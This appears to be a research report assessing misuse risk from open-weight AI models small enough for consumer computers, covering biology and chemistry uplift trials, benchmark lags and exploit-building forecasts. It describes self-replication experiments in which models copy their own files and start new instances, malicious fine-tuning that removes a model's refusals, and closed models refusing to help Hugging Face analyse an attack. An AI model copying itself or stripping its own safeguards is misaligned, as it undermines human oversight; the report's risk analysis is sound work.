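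Researchers who study self-copying test whether a model can transfer its own files to a new place and start a second copy. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that two open-weight models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, could do this in at least half of their trials. In a 2025 follow-up, 11 of 32 models succeeded, and the smallest had 14 billion parameters.

These results are less dramatic than they sound, because the researchers gave each model tools and free access to the machine. The task was mainly to copy files and start a program, with no security to defeat. To spread by itself, a model would also have to break into other computers and find enough memory on them. A 14-billion-parameter model needs about 8 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which many ordinary PCs have, while GLM-5.3 is too big for any of them. For now, models small enough to fit on a victim's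 computer are much worse at breaking in than larger ones.

### Attacks on record

One real attack with a consumer-size model is well documented. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware, known as LameHug, that targeted Ukrainian officials. It sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which returned commands for collecting information about the infected computer and copying documents. The team attributed the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. The model would have fitted on a computer with 32 GB of memory, but the attackers used a copy hosted by Hugging Face. The task was so easy that fixed commands would have done the same job, so the case shows that attackers are willing to experiment with such models, but not that the models gave them new abilities.

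Investigators could identify the model because the malware contained the requests and the address of the service. They would have had neither if the model had run on the attacker's own computer. The victim sees commands and network traffic, which look much the same whoever or whatever wrote them. Many cases of AI-assisted hacking become public because companies that run closed models search their records and publish what they find. No company keeps records for a model on someone's laptop, so public reports will overrepresent closed models even if attackers use local ones just as often.

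The victim of an attack by AI agents may not be able to tell at first what kind of model they run on. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff did not initially know whether they ran on a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or on an open-weight one, according to the company's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own agents, which were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face used an open-weight model for defence, running GLM-5.2 on its own servers after the closed models it tried first refused to analyse the attack commands.

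## How much could consumer-size models help someone make a biological weapon?

Consumer-size models now score well above human experts on written tests about laboratory work with viruses, and the best of them matches OpenAI's o3, the leading closed model on such a test in 2025. It is much less certain that these models would help anyone make a weapon. In the largest trial of real laboratory work, beginners with the best closed models of mid-2025 completed the work no more often than beginners with only the internet. The main public trials all used closed models or very large open-weight ones, so the evidence about models that fit in 32 GB is indirect.

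### What a model can and cannot supply

A model can explain biology that is scattered across thousands of papers, at whatever level the user needs. It can also help turn that knowledge into a plan and suggest why an experiment went wrong. Troubleshooting may matter most, because experiments fail often and someone working in secret has few people to ask.

A consumer-size model can't supply cells, chemicals, equipment or a laboratory, and it can't do the manual work. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and rarely write down, such as how to keep a culture free of contamination or judge by eye whether cells are healthy.

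Information can sometimes help a person get materials, though. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, and evaluators now test whether models can get around this screening. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the very large open-weight model Kimi K3 did best of 13 open-weight models on this test, with an average score of 46 percent. Other language models assigned the scores, and nobody ordered any DNA, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a real order would succeed.

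*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three ways to study misuse: automated tests, attempts by experts to get harmful help from a model, and trials that compare people who use the model with people who don't. Automated tests are by far the cheapest, and they provide nearly all the evidence on consumer-size models.

### Scores on biology tests

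The best-known automated test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. Virologists with PhDs wrote its 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model has to pick every true one and no false ones. Even with only four statements, a random guess is right about once in 15 tries. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. o3 scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the virologists.

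SecureBio has two similar tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts worry about, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers more general methods. Meta has published scores on all three tests for its own Muse Glimmer and two other consumer-size models, with Kimi K3 for comparison. The scores for two closed models from early 2026 come from Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*.

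| Model | Parameters (billions) | MBCT (%) | HPCT (%) | VCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 | 45.9 | 48.7 | 33.7 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 | 41.5 | 52.3 | 37.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 50.6 | 54.0 | 43.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 58.9 | 59.6 | 48.0 |
| Muse Spark | Closed | 54.4 | 55.7 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 51.9 | 63.0 | 49.5 |
| Human experts | | About 33 | About 31 | About 22 |

All three consumer-size models beat the experts on every test. Gemma 4 31B has about a ninetieth of Kimi K3's parameters but trails it by only 4.5 to 8.3 points, and its VCT score is about the same as o3's in 2025. Frontier models have improved since then. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) found that OpenAI's newest flagship scored about 61 percent on the VCT, not counting questions it refused.

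Muse Glimmer scores about 13 points below Muse Spark, the model it learned from, on two of the tests and 3 points below it on the third. Size can't fully explain the gap, since Gemma is about as big as Muse Glimmer and scores higher on all three.

Differences of a few points on the VCT mean little. Kimi K3 scores 48.0 percent in Meta's table but 50.5 percent in tests by Reflection AI, which used only the text questions from an updated version. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns that scores can be too high if a model saw similar questions in training. SecureBio designed the updated VCT to be harder to pass by shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores about the same on it as on the original. This suggests that Astra's original score wasn't inflated, but small models' scores still could be.

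Compressing the models to fit on a home computer may lower the scores a little. Meta reports that the 17 GB version of Muse Glimmer loses 1 percent on average across 15 common benchmarks. But compressed models tend to lose rare facts first, so the loss on specialised virology could be larger.

### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

A model's scores at release can understate the danger, because anyone can train open weights further. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make one of them as harmful as they could, which they call malicious fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

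They fine-tuned only gpt-oss-120b, which needs a 128 GB computer, and did not test gpt-oss-20b, the version that fits in 16 GB.

The researchers first removed gpt-oss's refusals with a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on general science questions. For biology, the researchers then trained it to answer specialist questions while using a web browser. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3 insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

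On OpenAI's four internal biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on tacit knowledge and below it on the other three. It scored above the expert baseline on long written answers about biological threats, but not on debugging protocols. On SecureBio's tests it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss also generally beat the other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. That comparison favours gpt-oss because the researchers did not fine-tune the others. When they tested the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser, another open-weight model scored at or near its level on most tests.

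For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, with access to a command line and a browser. This helped very little. On professional-level puzzles the gain was within the margin of error, and the model stayed below o3. Neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. The researchers estimated that the fine-tuned model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set.

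OpenAI uses the label "High" for a model that could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its safety advisers conclude in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that gpt-oss-120b did not reach this level, even after fine-tuning. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability to what open-weight models already offered, and they call the net new harm "limited" in the ICLR version of their paper (2026).

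This was a reasonable conclusion about gpt-oss in 2025, but both of its comparisons are now out of date. Reflection AI reports that GLM-5.2 scored 56.4 percent on the text questions of the updated VCT and Thinking Machines' largest Inkling model scored 55.5 percent, both without malicious fine-tuning or web browsing. Experts scored 21.1 percent. Both models are very large, but consumer-size models have improved too, and Qwen3.6 27B scores well above gpt-oss-120b on general benchmarks. o3 is also no longer a frontier model. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, released a few weeks before gpt-oss, as High capability in biology. *BioTIER* (2026) notes that Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 after assessing its biological risk, and that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold in Google DeepMind's framework.

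The finding that fine-tuning adds little hacking skill has aged even faster, as GLM-5.3's gains from further training show.

Other developers have since made similar comparisons. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a worst-case fine-tuning study of two Inkling models and concludes that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) finds that Meta's 32-billion-parameter programming model scores no higher than gpt-oss-120b and similar models on chemistry and biology. Such comparisons can all be correct while the capability of open models overall keeps rising. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and added that even small open models might eventually reach High.

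### Trials with people

Test scores don't measure how much a model helps its user. Two trials from mid-2025 compared beginners who could use frontier models with beginners who had only the internet, and the trials' results were very different.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied work done entirely on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each did longer tasks either with models or without them. They had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Those with models could use several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

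Access to models multiplied the beginners' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On the VCT, beginners scored 5.1 percent with the internet alone and 27.7 percent with models, compared with 22.2 percent for experts. On the HPCT, their score rose from 10.4 to 41.3 percent. The models often scored higher by themselves, so the beginners weren't getting the most out of them. On the MBCT, for example, the best model scored 49.2 percent alone, while people using models scored 25.3 percent.

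The other trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the providers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, including growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, the tasks imitate the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

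Only four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without. That difference just missed statistical significance. People with models got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

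The trial rules out a dramatic effect of those models on beginners, but not a modest one. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent to finish without models and 40.4 percent with them. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The participants' experience helps explain why models helped so much less here than on the computer tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because videos show how to do the physical work. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and beginners have trouble noticing such mistakes. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, since participants were given materials and a fully equipped laboratory, and did not have to combine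 the separate tasks into one project.

A third trial, by Reflection AI, compared two very large open-weight models. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, ten with Kimi K3 and ten with Reflection AI's own Beam, which has 501 billion parameters. An expert graded the plans. Eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one person accounted for about 85 percent of the Kimi K3 group's points. The trial had no group working without a model, so it can't establish Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives beginners material help. The low scores do show that access to a strong model doesn't quickly make most untrained people competent planners.

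### Do these results apply to models that fit in 32 GB?

The best consumer-size model scores about as well as the models in the two 2025 trials on the tests that both have taken. Gemma 4 31B matches o3 on the VCT and slightly exceeds the best model in the study by Zhang and colleagues on the MBCT. On the HPCT, the models in that study averaged 41.1 percent without human help, and all three consumer-size models in Meta's table score higher. Someone with a 32 GB computer could therefore plausibly get much of the benefit that beginners got on the computer tasks.

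The speed of a consumer computer would not be much of an obstacle. Participants in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes, and a 15 GB model on an M5 Max laptop can write up to about 25,000 tokens in that time. Many participants uploaded photographs of their work, which Muse Glimmer can also process.

Muse Glimmer often invents facts, which is a better reason for doubt. The participants on the computer tasks could compare answers from several leading models and ask one of them for long research reports with web sources. Someone relying on one small model would have fewer ways to catch an error, and a single wrong material can set laboratory work back by days. Two models with the same score on short questions may also differ in how well they guide someone through weeks of work, which none of these tests measures.

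The small effect in the laboratory probably carries over as well, because there is no obvious reason a model with about as much knowledge as o3 would teach manual skills better than o3 did. But the result comes from the models and users of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate, because both models and people's skill in using them are improving.

All three trials studied beginners. A trained biologist already has the manual skills that the beginners lacked, and is better able to ask precise questions and notice bad answers. They might therefore gain more from a model than a beginner would, or they might gain less because they need less explained.

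### Does the need for stored knowledge make small models safer?

Biology seems to depend more on stored facts than hacking does. Since a model can hold only a limited number of facts per parameter, a small one should be less dangerous in biology than its skill at programming would suggest. Repeated attempts don't make up for missing facts. When Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer each question many times and took its most common answer, its biology scores did not improve.

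The usual reply is that a small model can look the facts up. In the gpt-oss study, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Consumer-size models are good at searching. Muse Glimmer scores 74.6 percent and Qwen3.6 27B scores 71.1 percent on DeepSearch QA, which tests finding answers through long web searches. In tests by Chan and colleagues, giving a small model medical documents brought it almost level with GPT-4o at naming a patient's condition. Searching documents on the user's own disk also leaves no record with a search company.

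People can have the documents they need and still be unable to use them. Beginners with access to the whole internet scored only 5.1 percent on the VCT, and experts with the same access scored about 22 percent. Much of a model's value therefore comes from recognising which facts matter to a problem and applying them, and a small model needs some stored knowledge even to search well. Zhang and colleagues found weak evidence to the contrary in a long virology task where everyone was given the key published paper. Participants with models scored 53 percent and those without scored 58 percent, so the models gave no measurable benefit. The evidence is weak because the instructions accidentally left out a required part and some models refused to help.

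Search also can't find knowledge that nobody has written down. OpenAI built one of its tests from protocols that experts had used themselves and that weren't available online, and the questions covered physical details of the work. A browser should help less with those questions, and less with the skills that limited beginners in the laboratory trial.

On balance, the limit on stored knowledge offers only modest protection. Even without search, the best consumer-size model scores close to one 90 times its size on the three biology tests, so it evidently has room for much of the practical knowledge they cover. The limit may matter more for rarer knowledge. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test, which requires free-form answers to advanced research problems, would test this better, but Meta's published comparison of consumer-size models doesn't include it. Developers might try to keep dangerous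 knowledge out of a model during training, though Thinking Machines Lab calls this an open research question.

### Chemical weapons

There is much less evidence on chemical weapons. Reflection AI gave the 13 open-weight models it tested, including Muse Glimmer, the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has 408 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to chemical threats and leaves out the most sensitive details. Scores ranged from 58.6 to 78.2 percent, with GLM-5.3 highest. Guessing alone would give 25 percent. Correcting for this widens the range, with models answering about 45 to 71 percent of the questions without guessing.

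The test took each model's most probable answer letter without letting it reason first, so it may understate what reasoning models can do. Reflection AI's report also gives no human baseline for the test. As in biology, a model cannot supply the materials or do the work. But neither 2025 trial included chemistry, and no laboratory trial shows how much difference a model's advice would make in chemistry.

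## How quickly do frontier capabilities reach consumer machines?

On general benchmarks, the best consumer-size models have scored about as well as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag is probably longer, because developers can tune small models to well-known tests. If exploit building follows a similar pattern, a model that fits in 32 GB could match Claude Mythos Preview at that task between spring 2027 and early 2028, one to two years after Anthropic announced that model. The later part of that range is more likely, and it could easily take longer.

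### Months behind and points behind

Two common measures show how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The first is the number of months since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. The second is the difference between the open-weight model's score and that of the best closed model available on the same day. Epoch AI calls these the horizontal and vertical gaps, because on a graph of scores over time the first runs along the date axis and the second along the score axis.

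An open-weight model's lag in months and its gap in score can give quite different impressions of how far behind it is. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-5.4 had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). But Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The closed frontier had risen by 9 points in those few months, so a short lag went with a large gap in score. When closed models stop improving for a while, an open-weight model can be many months behind but only a point or two worse.

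The lag in months also looks backward. The 3.4 months tell us when closed models passed GLM-5.2's level, but not how long open-weight models would need to reach Fable 5's. Nobody can measure that until one of them gets there. By August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 and Fable 5 scored 62, according to Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60*. (Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 both had scores two points higher in August than in June, so only differences within the same month mean much.)

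### Models that fit on one gaming card

The most direct measurement for consumer-size models comes from an August 2025 Epoch AI study of models that fit on a single gaming graphics card. Epoch AI limited model size to 28 billion parameters for the 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the 32 GB RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 at the time. Both limits assume 4-bit weights and leave room for the software and a text of about 8,000 tokens.

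Epoch AI plotted the scores of the best open-weight models under the limit over time and fitted a straight line to them, then did the same for frontier models. The lag is the average distance between the two lines in months.

| Test | What it measures | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Several benchmarks combined | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 |
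| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, is a typical case. It scored 74 on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75.

Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than benchmarks suggest. The LM Arena result is consistent with this warning, since users there ask their own questions, which are harder for developers to prepare for. It's weak evidence, though, because votes also depend on style. Small models' LM Arena scores were also rising faster than those of frontier models, at 125 points a year compared with 80.

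Scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 allow a rough update of the lag. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, scores 144.9. That is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), then a year old, and o3 (147.3), then ten months old, so the lag was between 10 and 12 months, near the top of the 2025 range. The best closed model in February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores 156.6, almost 12 points above Qwen 3.5 Flash.

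This is only one model, and its score could be off by several points in either direction, but it provides no evidence that the lag for consumer-size models shrank between mid-2025 and early 2026.

### Open-weight models of any size

Very large open-weight models trail the frontier by less. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated their average lag since January 2023 at about 3 months, or 7 points on its index. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of 4 months, or 8 points. The increase is too small to show that open-weight models are falling further behind, because the 2025 estimate could be off by two months either way and Epoch AI calculated the two figures slightly differently.

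The 4-month lag also depends on a generous definition of catching up. Every score on the index is an estimate, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. If it must score higher outright, the lag rises to 6 months. The 8 points are also a sizable gap, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

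Open-weight models lag further behind closed models on private benchmarks than on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, or on close imitations of them, but they never see most private ones. One way to measure the lag is to count the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each score on a benchmark, in steps of 5 percent. In 2026, this lag is 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since.

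Tuning does not explain all of the difference. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions away from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower an open-weight model's score. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of the "private" tests, which would make the lag look longer than it is. But Epoch AI says its own estimate of 4 months may be too short, partly because open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks. Its *Open-weight models* also gives newer, longer lags for specific skills: about 7 months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly and 6 to 7 months for hacking.

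Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite trend in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They divide the history of language models into three eras and argue that open-weight models take about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. OpenAI's o1-preview started the era of reasoning models in September 2024, and an open-weight model matched it after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

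The two trends are compatible, because Cloutier and colleagues measure the time to match an early model of each era, while the frontier keeps advancing. Three eras are also very little evidence for a steady halving, and the result depends on which model opens each era. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks have limits, since they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

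### Two years on the same laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* measures the progress of small models by tracking the smartest open-weight model that the top MacBook Pro could run at different times, always with 128 GB of memory. In May 2024 it was Llama 3 70B, which scores 10 on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. By October 2025 it was gpt-oss-120B, which scores 33, and in May 2026 it was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scores 47.

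The improvement is large, but the survey is wrong to describe it as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors can be counted, whereas the index is an average of scores on a chosen set of tests. A model that scores 20 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 10, just as 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C.

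The apparent growth depends on how hard the tests are. jhammant's *The LLM Time Machine* compares two of the same models on the same kind of laptop, Qwen 2.5 72B from September 2024 and Qwen3.6 27B from April 2026. The score rose by about a fifth on MMLU-Pro, from 71 to 86, but nearly tripled on version 4.0 of the index, from 16 to 46. Growth also looks smaller when measured by failures instead of successes. If the index were a simple percentage, a rise from 10 to 47 would mean that failures fell from 90 to 53, a drop of less than half.

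A constant doubling time also leads to impossible forecasts. Another year at the same rate would take the score from 47 to 102, on an index made up mostly of percentages. (The survey's own extrapolation for May 2027 is 75, which doesn't follow from its doubling time.) A lag in months avoids these problems because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distances between them.

### The revised index of late 2026

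Artificial Analysis has since replaced most of the tests in its index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 5.0 consists of nine evaluations and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. It no longer includes GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, on which Epoch AI based much of its 2025 study. Tasks that require tools, such as a command line, make up 70 percent of the new index, and private tests make up 60 percent.

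| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Score on version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30 | 6 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 | 20 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 28 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 65 |

The best models of around 30 billion parameters score 45 points below Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, and well below the cheap GPT-6 Luna. Scores on version 5 of the index can't be compared with those from earlier versions. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 in August and scores 20 on version 5 because the tests are harder. Estimating the lag in months would require version 5 scores for older closed models.

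Consumer-size models still struggle with some programming and physics tasks. On FrontierCode 2.0, which requires changes to real open-source software, Qwen3.8 27B scores 15 percent and Nanbeige4.3-33B scores 11 percent, according to Artificial Analysis. On a set of hard problems from physics research, they score 4 and 16 percent respectively. They do much better at automating routine work in office software, scoring 48 and 53 percent.

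On everyday tasks, a small model on a consumer computer can match a larger one in the cloud. Tunguz, an investor, gave 25 tasks from his own work, such as summarising articles and researching start-ups, to Qwen3.8 27B on his own computer and to DeepSeek V4 Flash in the cloud. Another model graded the answers, and both averaged 8.0 out of 9. The smaller model wrote more than twice as many tokens and took 7.2 seconds per task instead of 1.1. The tasks were too easy to show how much better the larger model would be on difficult ones. People who use small models for routine work can therefore honestly report that these models have caught up, even though small models are far behind on tests like FrontierCode.

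### More ability per parameter

Small models have improved mainly because developers have learned to get more ability out of each parameter. To measure this, researchers estimated how many parameters a standard reference model would need to perform as well as a given model, then divided that by the given model's actual number of parameters. They called the result capability density. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) reports that the highest density among 51 open-weight models doubled about every 3.5 months, a trend known as the "densing law."

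If density doubles every 3.5 months, the number of parameters needed for a fixed level of ability halves in the same time:

parameters needed = parameters at the start × 2^(−months ÷ 3.5)

After a year, the same performance would take about a eleventh of the parameters. A 400-billion-parameter model's ability would then fit in 37 billion.

The law describes how past models performed on five older public benchmarks in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. All were base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants or agents. Performance on long tasks, such as building an exploit, may not follow the same schedule, and tuning to public benchmarks could have inflated the trend. Facts also take up space in the weights, so models can't keep shrinking at this rate without losing knowledge.

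Some recent gains look even faster than the densing law predicts. Osman compares Qwen3.6 27B with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B, which is about two months older and has nearly 15 times as many parameters. He reports that the smaller model performs better. Under the densing law, such a reduction would take 14 months. But the smaller model's clearest gains are in coding, and the larger one still does better on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. The larger model is also a mixture of experts with only 17 billion active parameters. Such models tend to need more total parameters than a dense model for the same ability, so switching to a dense model makes the gain look unusually large.

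Greater efficiency helps people with large computers as well as those with small ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, in which more people can afford to train a model of a given ability, from a performance effect, in which everyone gets a better model for the same investment. Suppose a university can afford one unit of computing power and a leading company can afford 100, and a new method halves the computing power needed for any level of ability. The university can now build a model that used to take two units, and the company can build one that used to take 200, so the company is still far ahead.

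They conclude that the largest investors will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that those capabilities will then spread as costs fall. Their argument is about training costs, but it also applies to memory, because most methods that get more ability into 32 GB also get more into a data centre. This would explain why consumer-size models can improve very quickly and still be far behind the frontier.

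Some improvements do favour developers behind the frontier. Distillation helps a small developer copy a stronger model's abilities, but the owner of the strongest model has less to copy. Where a task has a natural ceiling, as Tunguz's summaries probably do, these developers eventually catch up with the leader. An attacker only needs a model good enough to break into a particular target. Even with a constant lag behind the frontier, consumer machines eventually reach any fixed level of ability as the frontier advances.

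### From Mythos Preview to a large open-weight model

Claude Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits is a useful case for estimating when a frontier capability might reach consumer machines, because the model's announcement date is known and a large open-weight model has already come close to matching it. The estimate adds the time from the announcement until the large open-weight model came close to the time from then until a consumer-size model matches that large model. The target is a similar success rate on tests of exploit building. A consumer-size model that reached it could still fall short of Mythos Preview at other tasks, such as searching a huge codebase or taking over a whole network.

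The first step took about five months, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the release of GLM-5.3's weights around the start of September. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview's success rate in Anthropic's exploit tests. Epoch AI also lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

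Five months may be a little short for hacking as a whole, since Epoch AI puts the lag at 6 to 7 months. But the match has already happened for exploits, so the main uncertainty is how long the second step will take.

### From a large open-weight model to 32 GB

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, about 19 times the 40 billion that fit in 32 GB. Past releases give some idea of how long such a gap takes to close. The table compares large open-weight models with later consumer-size models on the same test, using scores reported by Epoch AI, DeepSeek and Artificial Analysis.

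| Large open-weight model | Consumer-size model | Test | Scores, large and small | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | EXAONE 4.0 32B | GPQA Diamond | 71.5 and 74 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated (May 2025) | Qwen 3.5 Flash (35B) | Epoch Capabilities Index | 142.2 and 144.9 | 9 |
| GLM-4.6 (September 2025) | Gemma 4 31B | Artificial Analysis index, version 4.0 | 33 and 39 | 6 |
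| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Qwen3.6 27B | Artificial Analysis index, version 4.0 | 47 and 46 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Qwen3.8 27B | Artificial Analysis index, August 2026 | 53 and 52 | 2 |

In the three cases where the small model scored higher, it came out 6 to 9 months after the large one. The true times could be shorter, because these sources may leave out a small model that beat the large one sooner. The two newest Qwen models came within a point of large models that were two or three months older. The score for Kimi K2.5 comes from *GLM-5 Scales Up*, and the August scores come from Willison (2026), *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Tunguz puts GLM-5.2 at 51, just below Qwen, but Artificial Analysis says GLM-5.3 scored 60, a gain of 7 points over GLM-5.2, which supports a score of 53 for GLM-5.2.

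The five comparisons don't show that GLM-5.3's hacking ability will fit on a gaming card within three months. They all use general benchmarks, and most of the tests behind them are public. Two models whose average scores are within a point of each other can also differ widely on particular tasks. Building exploits requires several things that small models do badly, including carrying out long chains of actions and recalling details of particular software.

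The difference between public and private tests can be used to correct roughly for this. Open-weight models trail closed ones by nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones. If the same is true of small open-weight models trailing large ones, a lag of 6 to 9 months becomes about 11 to 16 months. The ratio comes from a different comparison, but applying it is better than taking the public scores at face value.

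The densing law gives a separate estimate. Under this law, the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves every 3.5 months. Going from 753 billion parameters to 40 billion takes 4.2 halvings, or about 15 months. The same calculation works for the other memory budgets, counting from September 2026.

| Memory budget | Parameters that fit (billions) | Halvings from GLM-5.3 | Months | Approximate date |
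|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 GB | 320, at about 2.3 bits per weight | 1.2 | 4 | January 2027 |
| 32 GB | 40, at 4 bits | 4.2 | 15 | December 2027 |
| 16 GB | 20, at 4 bits | 5.2 | 18 | March 2028 |

The date for 128 GB is probably too early, because it doesn't account for the ability a model loses when its weights are compressed to about 2 bits each. The dates for 32 GB and 16 GB are based on the assumption that a law fitted to general benchmarks also holds for exploits.

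These estimates put the second step at 6 to 16 months and the capability's arrival in 32 GB of memory between March 2027 and January 2028. The early end requires exploit building to spread as fast as scores on public tests, which seems unlikely. The second half of 2027 is a reasonable central guess. A later date is possible because all the methods extend past trends and none uses a test of consumer-size models building hard exploits. If such tests show success rates near zero through mid-2027, the estimate should move to 2029 or later.

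### Two published forecasts

Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, is less optimistic about small machines. Writing in 2026, he estimates that a model at the level of Claude Fable 5 will fit on an ordinary 16 GB MacBook Air around the start of 2029. He extends the trends on the Artificial Analysis index for closed models, open-weight models and models that fit on a laptop, assuming that open-weight models trail by about four months.

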